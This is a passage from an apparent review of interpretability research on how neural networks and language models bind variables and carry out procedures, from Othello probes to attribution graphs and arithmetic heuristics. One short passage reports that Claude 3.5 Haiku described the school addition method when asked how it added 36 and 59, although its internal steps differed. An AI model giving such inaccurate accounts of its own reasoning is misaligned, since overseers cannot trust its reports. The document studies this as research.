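Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, treated the squares as roles and the states as fillers. Their probe learns a vector r_s for each square, a vector f_c for each state, and a linear map M that turns the model's activation vector h into a matrix B. It then scores each combination as

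score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c, where B = M(h).

For each square, the probe predicts the state with the highest score. With 52-number vectors for squares and two-number vectors for states, it was 99% accurate, as were the linear probes. It had 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes.

Separating squares from states captures something specific about how the 192 directions relate to one another, not just redundancy that any form of compression could exploit. Lee and colleagues tested this by compressing the linear probes with a standard method that makes no assumptions about squares and states. With about as many adjustable numbers as the tensor product probe, the compressed probes were only 85% accurate. They needed about one and a half times as many to reach 99%.

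The probe also learned something about the layout of the board, although neither it nor Othello-GPT had been given this information. About 60% of the squares with the most similar vectors were neighbours on the board. Distances in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in similarity between square vectors, compared with 24% for a probe trained on real positions with a random code in place of the model's activations. Typical patterns of Othello games therefore account for some, but not all, of what the probe learned about the layout.

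When Lee and colleagues changed the state of a square in the probe's matrix and translated the change back into activations, the model predicted the legal moves for the new board with almost no errors. Adding the directions from ordinary linear probes worked about equally well, so the experiment can't show whether the model itself separates squares from states, and they say they are not claiming that it does. They also point out that their probe, with 64 numbers for each square, could store all the linear directions separately, which is the same weakness that DISCOVER has.

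### Recovering other methods from one fit

If activations follow the formula, several other methods for analysing networks should work for the same reason. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted the formula once for each set of activation vectors and derived these methods from it. They used small recurrent networks that copied or reversed number sequences, three language models, and three models that turn sentences into vectors.

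One such method is vector analogy. According to the formula, changing the second number in a sequence from 1 to 5 always adds W((f_5 − f_1) ⊗ r_second), whatever the other numbers are. It follows that

h(2 1 7) − h(3 1 0) + h(3 5 0) ≈ h(2 5 7).

In the recurrent networks, the left-hand side was closest to the correct sequence 99.2% of the time. The analogies worked at least as well when Zhang and McCoy calculated the change from the fitted formula instead of from two real vectors.

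A linear probe for the subject of a sentence should amount to unbinding the subject role. Zhang and McCoy approximately reversed W, unbound the subject role, and compared the result with each filler vector. These steps are all linear, so they combine into a single linear probe, which did about as well as one trained on labelled examples. Subject and object probes built this way use the same filler vectors and differ only in the role they unbind, a connection that training the two probes separately would not have revealed.

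A sparse autoencoder constructed with one dictionary entry for each filler-role pair, such as "actor" as subject, explained 96% of the variance on average, slightly less than the trained autoencoders did. Dictionary entries that look unrelated may therefore share a filler or role.

Finally, they applied the formula to activation patching. They used the first sentence's activation and the difference between the two sentences' subjects to calculate the activation to copy in, instead of running the model on the second sentence to get it. In all three language models, the effects of these calculated patches had a correlation of at least 0.9998 with the effects of ordinary patches.

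These results are weaker evidence for reusable fillers and roles than they look. A code that adds up unrelated vectors for pairs such as "actor-as-subject" and "chef-as-subject" would also produce good analogies and patches, because changing the subject from actor to chef would still always add the same vector. The test on unseen pairs can distinguish the two codes. Zhang and McCoy report a small experiment of this kind, and the formula did generalise to pairs missing from its training. But all their sentences had the form "the actor will see the chef", so the results do not show whether one formula can cover the variety of ordinary text. The formula explained a little over 60% of the variance in some cases for the language models, compared with more than 90% for the models designed to turn sentences into vectors.

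### Other ways to multiply

A tensor product is not the only way to bind a filler to a role. The matrix grows quickly, since a filler vector and a role vector of 100 numbers each produce 10,000 products. Researchers have therefore developed related codes, known as vector symbolic architectures, many of which keep the result the same length as the original vectors. One of them, Multiply-Add-Permute, binds two vectors by multiplying their matching entries. In the example with cats and dogs, this gives

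(1, 0) × (1, 1) + (0, 1) × (1, −1) = (1, −1)

for "cats chase dogs" and (1, 1) for "dogs chase cats". These are the diagonals of the two matrices from the tensor product. Another code, Holographic Reduced Representations, adds up entries of the matrix along diagonals that wrap around its edges. Such codes save space, but reading a filler back out is usually less exact.

In both cases, a linear map can turn the full matrix into the shorter code. McCoy and colleagues point out that, with suitable choices of W and the filler and role vectors, their formula covers all the major codes of this kind. DISCOVER can therefore fit a network that uses any of them, but we can't tell from a good fit which one the network uses. They consider this acceptable because their hypothesis is about what the codes share, which is that they tie fillers to roles by multiplication and combine the results by addition.

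They also do not claim that networks compute tensor products, and they compare their work to describing a finished feather without studying how feathers grow. Most network designs have no built-in step for computing tensor products. A transformer would have to build such a code from attention and MLPs, and later layers would need a way to find the filler of a particular role.

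## How language models bind values to variables

The filler-role formula describes how a vector encodes a sentence, but not how a model creates the bindings as it reads or retrieves them later. For example, a model might be given the prompt "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Bangkok. Which city does Bob live in?" It can't have learned the answer in training, because the link between Bob and Bangkok exists only in the prompt. Its activations have to record who lives in which city until the question arrives.

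A computer program would use a variable to keep track of Bob's city. It would store "Bangkok" at some address in memory, record that Bob's city is at that address, and look there when it needs the city. Programmers call this last step dereferencing. The address does not depend on the value, so the program can store any city there, and the lookup is exact whether the program has two variables or two thousand.

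### Tags that link a person to a city

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied prompts like this one, mainly in LLaMA 30B. Their main version said "the capital city of France" instead of "Paris", so the model also had to work out the city. If we ignore that step, their proposal is that the model attaches one abstract tag to Alice and Paris and another to Bob and Bangkok, then answers the question by looking for the city with Bob's tag.

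They first tested this by copying activations from a second prompt, such as one where Carol lives in Rome and Dan lives in Cairo. Paris and Rome both have the first tag, so if the vectors at "Paris" contain only the city and its tag, replacing them with the vectors at "Rome" should make the model place Alice in Rome and leave Bob in Bangkok. The model's answers changed as predicted. When the researchers copied both "Carol" and "Rome", the model placed Carol in Rome and had no clear answer for Alice.

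The model does not seem to match people with cities by where the words appear in the text. LLaMA adds position information when attention compares two words, so the researchers could change a word's apparent position without changing its vector. When they swapped the apparent positions of the two cities, the answers hardly changed, apart from a general bias toward whichever city seemed to come later.

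Feng and Steinhardt then asked what form the tags take. They proposed that the model simply adds a tag to the vector for each city:

h(Paris) = f(Paris) + b₁ and h(Bangkok) = f(Bangkok) + b₂,

where f is the part that depends on the city and b₁ and b₂ are the tags. People have their own pair of tag vectors. Unlike a tensor product representation, this code needs no multiplication, because a transformer has a separate vector at each word and each tag mixes only with the name or city it belongs to.

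To test this, the researchers estimated the difference b₂ − b₁ by averaging over 500 prompts. They added it to the vector for the first city and subtracted it from the vector for the second, which should swap the cities' tags. They did the same with the people. The accuracies below are the share of answers that match the original text, after correcting for any general preference for the first or second city.

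| Tags exchanged | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Cities | 0% | 3% |
| People | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Exchanging one set of tags reversed the bindings, and exchanging both sets restored them. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the model uses the tags, because general damage to the activations would not explain why the second exchange undoes the effect of the first.

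Like a memory address, a tag does not depend on the value attached to it. The model also reuses tags across tasks. In a version with three people, Feng and Steinhardt removed the differences between the tags, which reduced accuracy to about chance (33%). Adding differences taken from a task about people's favourite foods raised accuracy to 80%, and those from a task about coloured shapes raised it to 71%, compared with 88% for differences from the original task. Feng and Steinhardt found the tags in every sufficiently large model they tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families, and the swaps worked better in larger models.

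The tags are points in a continuous space and, unlike memory addresses, they become hard to tell apart when their values are close. Feng and Steinhardt made new tags by adding and subtracting multiples of existing ones, and many of these worked. But when they gave two pairs tags that were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is consistent with choosing between two cities at random.

Not every kind of binding uses tags. In a multiple-choice task where the prompt linked the letters A and C to the words "Positive" and "Negative", another model, Tulu 13B, seemed to store each letter directly with its word. Copying in the activations at the end of "Negative" from a prompt with the letters swapped changed which letter the model used, even though the word was the same in both prompts.

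### Finding a city by position, content or pointer

Later research suggested that tags mainly encode order. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) reports that a 2024 study by Qin Dai and colleagues found a small subspace that encodes the order of the pairs, and that editing it changed which attribute the model assigned to which entity. This is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's test of word positions, because the vector at "Bangkok" can still encode that it belongs to the second pair after an experimenter changes the word's apparent position.

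Retrieval by order works well for two or three pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of up to 20 groups. They found that the models combine three ways of finding the answer.

Retrieval by position uses a pair's place in the list. If Bob is in the second pair, the model retrieves the second city. Retrieval by content uses the name. Since "Bangkok" comes after "Bob", attention can copy the name into the vector at "Bangkok", and the model can later retrieve the city whose vector contains "Bob".

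Retrieval by content does not work for the reverse question, "Who lives in Bangkok?", because the vector at "Bob" can't contain a city that appears later in the text. Instead, the vector at "Bangkok" can store a pointer to "Bob". When asked about Bangkok, the model retrieves the pointer and follows it to the name. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call retrieval by content "lexical" and retrieval by pointer "reflexive".

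In an ordinary prompt, all three methods give the same answer. The researchers therefore constructed pairs of prompts that make them disagree. With people and cities, the design looks like this:

- Original prompt: Alice lives in Paris, Bob in Bangkok, Carol in Tokyo and Dan in Cairo. Where does Dan live?
- Second prompt: Bob lives in Paris, Alice in Tokyo, Carol in Bangkok and Dan in Cairo. Where does Alice live?

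The researchers copy the vector at the last word of the second prompt into the original, just before the model retrieves the answer. The new answer shows what the vector contained:

| Information copied | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|
| The second pair (position) | Bangkok |
| The name "Alice" (content) | Paris |
| A pointer to "Tokyo" | Tokyo |
| Nothing that the model uses | Cairo |

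With 20 groups, position almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers were items close to the right position, so the model seemed to locate that position only roughly. The problem grew as the researchers lengthened the list from 3 groups to 20. Earlier studies that used lists of two pairs could easily miss it, because such lists have no middle.

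In the middle of the list, models relied more on the other two methods, and the balance between them depended on the order of words within each group. They relied mainly on the pointer when the answer came first in its group and on content when it came last. When the answer was the second of three words, they used both.

The model might answer "Tokyo" because the copied vector contains a pointer, or because it already contains the final answer. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that its answer did not occur in the original. If the vector contained the answer, the model should still give it, but a pointer would have no matching word to retrieve. When they copied the vector at the layer they had been studying, the model did not give the new answer. It did when they copied the vector one layer later, so by that layer the model had already used the pointer to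 retrieve the word.

They also blocked attention between selected words in Gemma 2 2B. When the model needed a pointer, accuracy fell to 6% if the word in the question could not attend to its earlier occurrence or the token after it. When the model could use content, accuracy stayed at 90% even if that word could not attend to any item in the list. This fits the proposed difference between the methods, since the name in the question already provides the content, but the model has to get a pointer from the list.

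### Predicting the combination

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three methods in a formula that gives each item i in the list a score:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R].

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the items selected by position, content and pointer. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, so items near the selected position also receive some score. Its width σ depends on where i_P is in the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w_lex and w_ref can vary with place in the list. The scores determine a probability for each item.

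For a task about musicians in Gemma 2 2B, the researchers ran 150 interventions for every combination of i_P, i_L and i_R. With 20 groups, this gave 20³ = 8,000 average probability distributions. They fitted the formula to 70% of these and held back the rest for validation and testing. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical distributions, the formula scored 0.95 on average. A version using only position scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every item the same probability (0.5). Treating position as a single exact place instead of a bell curve reduced the full formula's score to 0.85.

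Averaging over 150 interventions removes much of the variation between prompts, so the 0.95 does not mean that the formula predicted 95% of individual answers. But the researchers found similar trends on a second task and in Qwen2.5 7B, and the comparison rules out position as the whole explanation.

The redundancy makes the system more reliable. A program needs only one way to find a variable because its addresses stay exact. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made position and either content or the pointer select the same answer, Gemma consistently gave that answer. The researchers also inserted irrelevant sentences between the groups. With about 10,000 extra tokens, the model had almost no usable position information for the first half of the list, except for the first group, and content had less effect too. They suggest this may help explain why language models often miss information in the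 middle of long texts.

### Following chains of assignments

In a program, the value of a variable can be another variable. An English equivalent is "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives where Alice lives." Wu and colleagues trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters on short programs made of such statements, with letters as variables and digits as values. Each program had 16 assignments and ended with a question about one variable. Finding the answer took one to four steps, and the other assignments were distractions. For example, a program might include the lines "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", and then ask for z.

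The model learned the task in stages:

| Training steps | Accuracy | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0–800 | About 12% | Guesses a digit |
| 1,200–14,000 | Jumps to 56% | Often uses a digit from the first two lines |
| 34,000–105,400 | Rises from 56% to 99% | Follows the assignments |

The shortcut in the middle stage worked fairly often because long chains tended to begin near the top of the program. In the end, the model answered more than 99.9% of new programs correctly. A second model, trained without 10% of the combinations of variables and digits, did about as well, so it had not just memorised which digits each variable could have.

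To trace how the model finds the answer, Wu and colleagues changed the first digit in the chain, for instance from 8 to 3, and patched activations from the changed program into the original, one position and layer at a time. In the middle layers, the digit moved from "8" to the "b" on the right of the next assignment, then to the "q" in the one after that, and finally to the question. One attention head helped with both the second and third steps, which suggests that the model reuses part of a procedure instead of learning each step separately.

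The model also represented variable names and values separately, so a value could be changed without changing the name, as in a computer's memory. Wu and colleagues found 10 principal components that encoded digits and 26 that encoded variable names. Swapping only the digit components produced the expected answer 92% of the time, and swapping only the name components did so 87% of the time.

But the model did not keep a full list of variables and their values. Linear probes at the end of each line recovered at most 31% of the values assigned so far, and they recovered all of them together in only 9% of cases. These probes might have missed a nonlinear code, but the interventions also suggest that the model passes values along chains instead of storing them all in one place.

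The model kept its early shortcut for programs whose answer was on the first line. In these programs, the first layers still moved information from that line straight to the end of the program. This worked for programs of the usual length, but accuracy fell sharply for programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines. When the answer was on a later line, the model did well on programs of 2 to 25 lines. A model can therefore have a general procedure and still fail on an easy case because it uses a shortcut instead.

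If the answer was not on the first two lines, the model could also follow chains of up to 13 steps, although it was trained on chains of at most four. The mechanism Wu and colleagues traced does not fully explain this. Moving a digit through 13 steps at one step per layer would take more than the model's 12 layers, and in four-step programs their interventions could not trace the digit past the second assignment. The model may have a way to combine steps that these tests did not reveal.

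### Attention heads that work with variables

In the tasks so far, the prompt stated which value belongs to which variable. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3 70B had to work out the variables from examples. A prompt might read "Alice Bob Alice, Carol Dan Carol, Emma Fred". Both complete examples follow the pattern ABA, so the next word should be "Emma". If they followed the pattern ABB, it would be "Fred". The researchers used random English tokens so that the model could not rely on familiar word combinations. It answered 95% of the prompts correctly.

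They proposed that three kinds of attention head solve the task in turn. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the last word of each example with the words before it. In "Alice Bob Alice", the last word matches the first. The heads pass on the position of the match instead of the name, so "Alice Bob Alice" and "Carol Dan Carol" produce similar vectors, which stand for the variable A. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the examples to predict which variable comes next. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word that this variable stands for in the unfinished example, which is a form of dereferencing.

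The causal test separates a variable from the word that fills it. It pairs the prompt above with "Bob Alice Alice, Dan Carol Carol, Fred Emma". Each example ends in the same word as before, but the pattern is ABB, so that word is B instead of A. The correct answer to both prompts is "Emma", so copying that word from one to the other would change nothing. But if a head carries the variable, copying its output from the second prompt into the first should change the answer to "Fred". Yang and colleagues used this test to identify the first two kinds of head. To find the retrieval heads, they kept the pattern the same and swapped the two words in the unfinished example.

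They then removed the heads with the largest effects, and the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero for each of the three kinds. To get the same result with other heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them. The symbolic induction heads were mostly different from ordinary induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence of words. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.13.

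The variables were not completely abstract. When Yang and colleagues compared the outputs of the first two kinds of head, prompts with the same variable had similar vectors, and prompts with the same words did too, to a lesser extent. An address in a program, by contrast, contains no trace of the value stored there. The researchers suggest that the influence of the words may explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others, even when the logical form is the same.

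### How training data affects the result

Yang and colleagues studied a model that was already trained, so they could not tell why these heads had developed. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on a similar task with one complete example per prompt. For each of the two patterns, they averaged the activations at the last word of the example. They added the difference between the two averages to the activations for a new prompt and measured how often the network's answer changed to the one the other pattern would give.

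The result depended heavily on how varied the training data was. With a vocabulary of 100 words and two patterns, a transformer solved the task, but the intervention changed only 5% of its answers. The intervention changed 95% of answers with ten patterns, and nearly all of them with two patterns and at least 500 words. In another experiment, some words appeared only as A or only as B during training. The more such words the training data contained, the less often the intervention worked, although the model's accuracy on ordinary test prompts stayed high. A network can therefore give the right answers by learning which words usually fill which role, without an abstract code for the pattern.

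Li and Webb's transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two kinds. The transformers seemed to rotate the parts of the vector that held the two words, so that the correct word ended up where the output stage could read it. A model can therefore solve such a task without the full sequence of heads found in Llama.

The intervention also changed every answer in a multilayer perceptron, which has no attention. Li and Webb found the same in a binding task with inputs such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". They conclude that varied data matters more than the design of the network. This may be true of short inputs with a fixed layout, but the perceptron received each word through its own group of input units, much like Hinton and colleagues' separate groups for agents and patients, so it never had to find Bob's city in a text where his name could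 appear anywhere.

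## Recovering rules and procedures

A network that finds Bob's city behaves as if it followed a rule, such as "find the person in the question and give that person's city". The word "rule" can mean several things here, and each needs different evidence. It can mean a regularity (a statement that correctly describes the network's behaviour), a procedure (a series of steps that the network carries out), or a stored instruction that the network looks up and follows.

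A falling stone's motion fits an equation, but the stone does not calculate anything. The adding circuit in a pocket calculator carries out the steps of binary addition, but its fixed wiring determines those steps and it reads no instructions. A computer running a program fetches each instruction from memory, so changing the instruction changes what the computer does.

### The past tense of English verbs

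In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to turn the sounds of an English verb into the sounds of its past tense. It had 460 input units connected to 460 output units, with no hidden layer. Each unit stood for a combination of features of a sound and its two neighbours. They trained the network on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 others, most of them regular. The network went through stages similar to those of children. It first learned forms like "came", began to make mistakes like "comed" after they added the larger set, and recovered with more training.

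Linguists usually explain the past tense as a procedure that looks for the verb in a list of exceptions and adds "-ed" if the verb is not there. Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network that produced both "walked" and "came" with the same weights. It had no list of exceptions and no separate step for adding an ending, although "add -ed" describes many of its answers. They concluded that a rule can describe a system's behaviour without being contained in the system.

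The two accounts differ on unusual verbs. A procedure that adds "-ed" works for any verb, however it sounds, while the network's answer depended on the sounds of the verbs it had learned. In 1988, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince pointed out that the network gave "membled" as the past tense of "mail", a mistake that adding an ending could not produce. They also attributed its temporary trouble with irregular verbs to the sudden change in the training list. Their criticism is strong evidence about how this network worked, but a network with hidden layers might still learn a separate step for the ending.

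### Decision trees fitted to a network's answers

One way to extract a rule from a network is to treat it as a black box and fit a simpler model to its outputs. TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik developed in the 1990s, fits a decision tree. A decision tree tests the input, follows a branch that depends on the result, and repeats this until it reaches a decision.

TREPAN trains a decision tree on the network's answers instead of the correct ones. As the tree grows, fewer training examples reach each branch, so TREPAN generates new inputs that fit the branch and uses the network to classify them. It extends the tree where doing so is likely to improve it most. A test in the tree can have the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?", which would otherwise take several tests of a single condition.

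Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the tree and the network agree. Fidelity differs from accuracy because a faithful tree has to reproduce the network's mistakes. But even a tree with perfect fidelity may work differently from the network. Suppose a network answers "yes" when at least two of three binary inputs are 1. It could do this by adding the inputs and comparing the sum with 1.5. A decision tree that checks the inputs one at a time would give the same answers by a different procedure.

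### Automata from recurrent networks

A finite automaton is a natural choice of rule for a network that reads a sequence. It is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time and looks up its next state in a table. For example, the following automaton determines whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones. It starts in the even state.

| Current state | After reading 0 | After reading 1 |
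|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Odd |
| Odd | Odd | Even |

A recurrent network could do this task with a single state unit, h, which starts at −1. The network adds 0.02 to h when it reads a 0 and reverses the sign of h when it reads a 1. It answers "odd" if h is above zero and "even" otherwise. For the string 1011, h goes from −1 to 1, 1.02, −1.02 and 1.02, so the network correctly answers "odd".

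In 1996, Christian Omlin and Lee Giles described a way to extract an automaton from a recurrent network. They divide the range of each state unit into intervals, which cuts the state space into boxes. Starting from the network's initial state, they feed in each possible symbol and record which box the new state falls into. They repeat this from every new box until they find no more. Each box becomes a state of the automaton, and a standard algorithm then merges states that behave identically.

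Cutting the range of h at zero gives the example two boxes. From h = −1, an input of 0 leads to −0.98, in the same box, and an input of 1 leads to 1, in the other box. From h = 1, an input of 0 leads to 1.02, in the same box, and an input of 1 leads back to −1. The search therefore ends with exactly the table above.

Yet the network does not compute parity. After 51 zeros in a row, h has risen to 0.02 and the network outputs "odd", although the string contains no ones. The network and the automaton agree on every string of up to 50 symbols, more than two quadrillion strings in all. The search missed the problem because it tested only one point from each box, and points just below zero behave differently from −1. Smaller boxes could reveal the drift, but their number grows quickly. Ten state units with five intervals each already give almost ten million boxes.

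Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav found a way to look for such errors in 2018. They used an established algorithm, L*, which runs the network on chosen strings and builds an automaton that fits the outputs. L* also requires a check that its automaton matches the network on all strings, but no finite number of tests can confirm this. The researchers therefore made a second automaton from a rough division of the network's state space and looked for strings on which the two automata disagreed. They ran the network on those strings. If L*'s automaton was wrong, they gave L* the string as a counterexample. Otherwise, they refined the division of the state space.

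This exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network, trained to recognise a simple form of email address, made no mistakes on its training or test examples. But it also accepted strings such as "25.net", which has no @ sign.

Even an automaton that matched a network on every string would only establish a regularity in the network's behavior. The network could count the ones and check at the end whether the total is even, or it could switch between two states as it reads. Researchers have to examine its internal states to tell which it does. If the network switches states, for example, copying its state after "1" into a run on "00" should change the answer from "even" to "odd".

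### Induction heads

Researchers can also start inside the network and work out what its parts do. In 2021, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic found one of the best-known examples in small transformers that had attention but no MLPs. When a text contains "Bob Smith" and "Bob" appears again later, these models predict "Smith" next.

If "Bob Smith" appears earlier in a text, two attention heads in different layers can together predict "Smith" when "Bob" appears again. The earlier head copies information from each token to the next, so the vector at "Smith" records that the previous token was "Bob". At the second "Bob", the later head, called an induction head, attends to the position whose previous token was "Bob" and raises the probability of the word there, "Smith". The same steps work for almost any pair of tokens, so the model does not have to learn each pair separately.

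In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues looked for induction heads in larger models by giving them repeated sequences of random tokens. They found many heads that attended to the token after the previous occurrence of the current one and made the model more likely to predict that token next. In small attention-only models, removing these heads made the model worse at using earlier text. But a head's behaviour on repeated random tokens does not show that it works by the same two steps in a larger model, or that it does nothing else in ordinary text.

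### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues gave a more complete account of a procedure in a network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7, because the count starts again at 0 after 112.

The network turned each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. It represented this angle by its sine and cosine. To combine two numbers a and b, it used the identities

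cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

It then scored each possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

If c is the right answer, then a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the score is 1, the highest possible value. With k = 1, however, an answer off by one still scores 0.998. With k = 14, that answer scores only 0.71, but one off by eight scores 0.998. The network added up the scores for five values of k, so only the right answer had a high total.

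Nanda and colleagues first suspected that the network used this procedure because its number vectors consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at a few frequencies. They then found the products of sines and cosines in the activations of the MLP's units, and the final sines and cosines in the weights that produce the output. The network could no longer do the task when they removed the five frequencies from the output, but it did slightly better when they removed all the others.

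The training history also fits this account. The network was trained on only 30% of the possible pairs. It quickly memorised these, but its accuracy on the rest jumped much later. Nanda and colleagues tracked the frequencies during training and found that the procedure had developed gradually before the jump.

But other networks can solve the same problem differently. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues studied small transformers with a slightly different design and found that some averaged the points for a and b on the circle. The midpoint also determines the sum, but it lies close to the centre when the two points are nearly opposite, so the network's confidence depends on the difference between a and b. Both procedures can produce the right answer for every pair.

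### How an attribution graph is built

A language model performs many tasks, so researchers cannot expect one formula to explain it, but they can trace how it produces a particular word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the method from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025).

The method replaces the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder represents an activation vector with a few dictionary entries, or features, but it uses them to predict the MLP's output rather than to rebuild the vector. Each cross-layer feature reads the vector at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

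A model with these replacements does not always behave like the original. In an 18-layer test model, the version with the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original only half the time, on prompts where the original was right but not very confident. For a given prompt, the researchers therefore add the remaining errors back in and fix the attention patterns to those of the original model. The resulting "local replacement model" has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt, though it may respond differently to a change.

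With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is simple to calculate. If a source feature s has activity a_s and the connection to a target feature t has strength w, the source contributes

A = a_s × w

to the target's input. A source with an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 1. An attribution graph draws the features as nodes and these contributions as arrows. It also contains nodes for the words in the prompt, the possible outputs and the errors, which have no interpretation.

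Even for a short prompt, the full graph can have millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the ones that matter least to the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the share of the behaviour explained by 20%. Researchers then label the features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones together by hand. Since the graph describes the replacement model, they test their findings by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

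### From Dallas to Austin

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". The graph that Lindsey and colleagues built shows the model both working out that Dallas is in Texas and using a memorised connection between the two cities. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". A more direct connection from Dallas to Austin also contributes.

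Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model gave other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that were not capitals. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

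The swap changed the model's answer to the capital of the new state, which is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step. Swaps also worked with places other than US states, but some of these needed a stronger change, so the procedure may depend partly on the kind of place in the intermediate step.

### Adding 36 and 59

For the sum 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel paths. In one, which estimated the size of the answer, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. In the other, which worked out the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to features for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths gave 95.

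An approximate sum and a last digit can together be enough for an exact result, though neither path gives the answer alone. If the last digit is 5, the possible answers are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be less than five away from the right one. An estimate of 92 gives 95, because 92 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. This explanation does not match the steps in the graph. It is evidence that the model has learned to describe the school method, but not that it used that method here.

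The model also reused part of its addition procedure, and not only a representation, in texts with no visible addition problem. It used the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 in a list of citations, where the journal *Polymer* had reached volume 36. The model predicted a publication year ending in 5, using features for a journal founded around 1960. Replacing the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. In a table of astronomical measurements, the same feature helped predict when an observation would end.

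Sometimes an addition is only an intermediate step in a calculation. In the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 promoted the answer "9", but they also fed into features for the multiplication, and the model correctly answered "27". Other features that recognised the type of expression helped determine which effect was stronger.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues found that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even then, they say the results cover only a small fraction of what the model does. Their simplified diagrams also depend on how they chose to label and group the features.

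Because the method copies the attention patterns, a graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why attention moved it there. This is a serious limitation for procedures that mostly involve finding the right item, such as retrieving Bob's city. The dictionary can also split one general step into several narrow ones, so the model may seem to use different procedures on two prompts when it uses the same one.

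When Lindsey and colleagues test the graph by changing a feature, they hold earlier layers at values calculated from the replacement model, which guarantees that some of the effects in those layers will match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual output, such as the change from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied arithmetic without building a replacement model. They gave Llama 3 8B and three other models prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and patched in activations from other problems to find which parts affected the answer. A few attention heads brought the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the middle and later layers produced the answer. When the researchers kept this circuit and replaced all other activations with their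 averages, it retained 96% of the full model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer.

They then looked at individual neurons. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough for most of the model's performance on each operation. The researchers plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and compared the plots with patterns they had defined in advance. One neuron was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and promoted the numbers in that range. Others responded, for example, when one of the numbers was even or when the result had a certain remainder when divided by a particular number. Of the important neurons, 91% fitted at least one such pattern.

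They call these partial rules heuristics, and they hypothesize that many heuristics each add a little to the score of the right answer. To test this, they deleted all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on the problems the heuristic applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. They also deleted together the neurons for the heuristics that should apply to a given problem. This did much more damage than deleting the same number of neurons from heuristics that should not apply.

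The model's mistakes also fit this account. Problems it got wrong had at least as many relevant neurons as problems it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. Some neurons failed to respond to inputs that fit their pattern, and some gave the correct answer too little weight. A rule like "active when the first number is even" therefore only approximately describes such a neuron.

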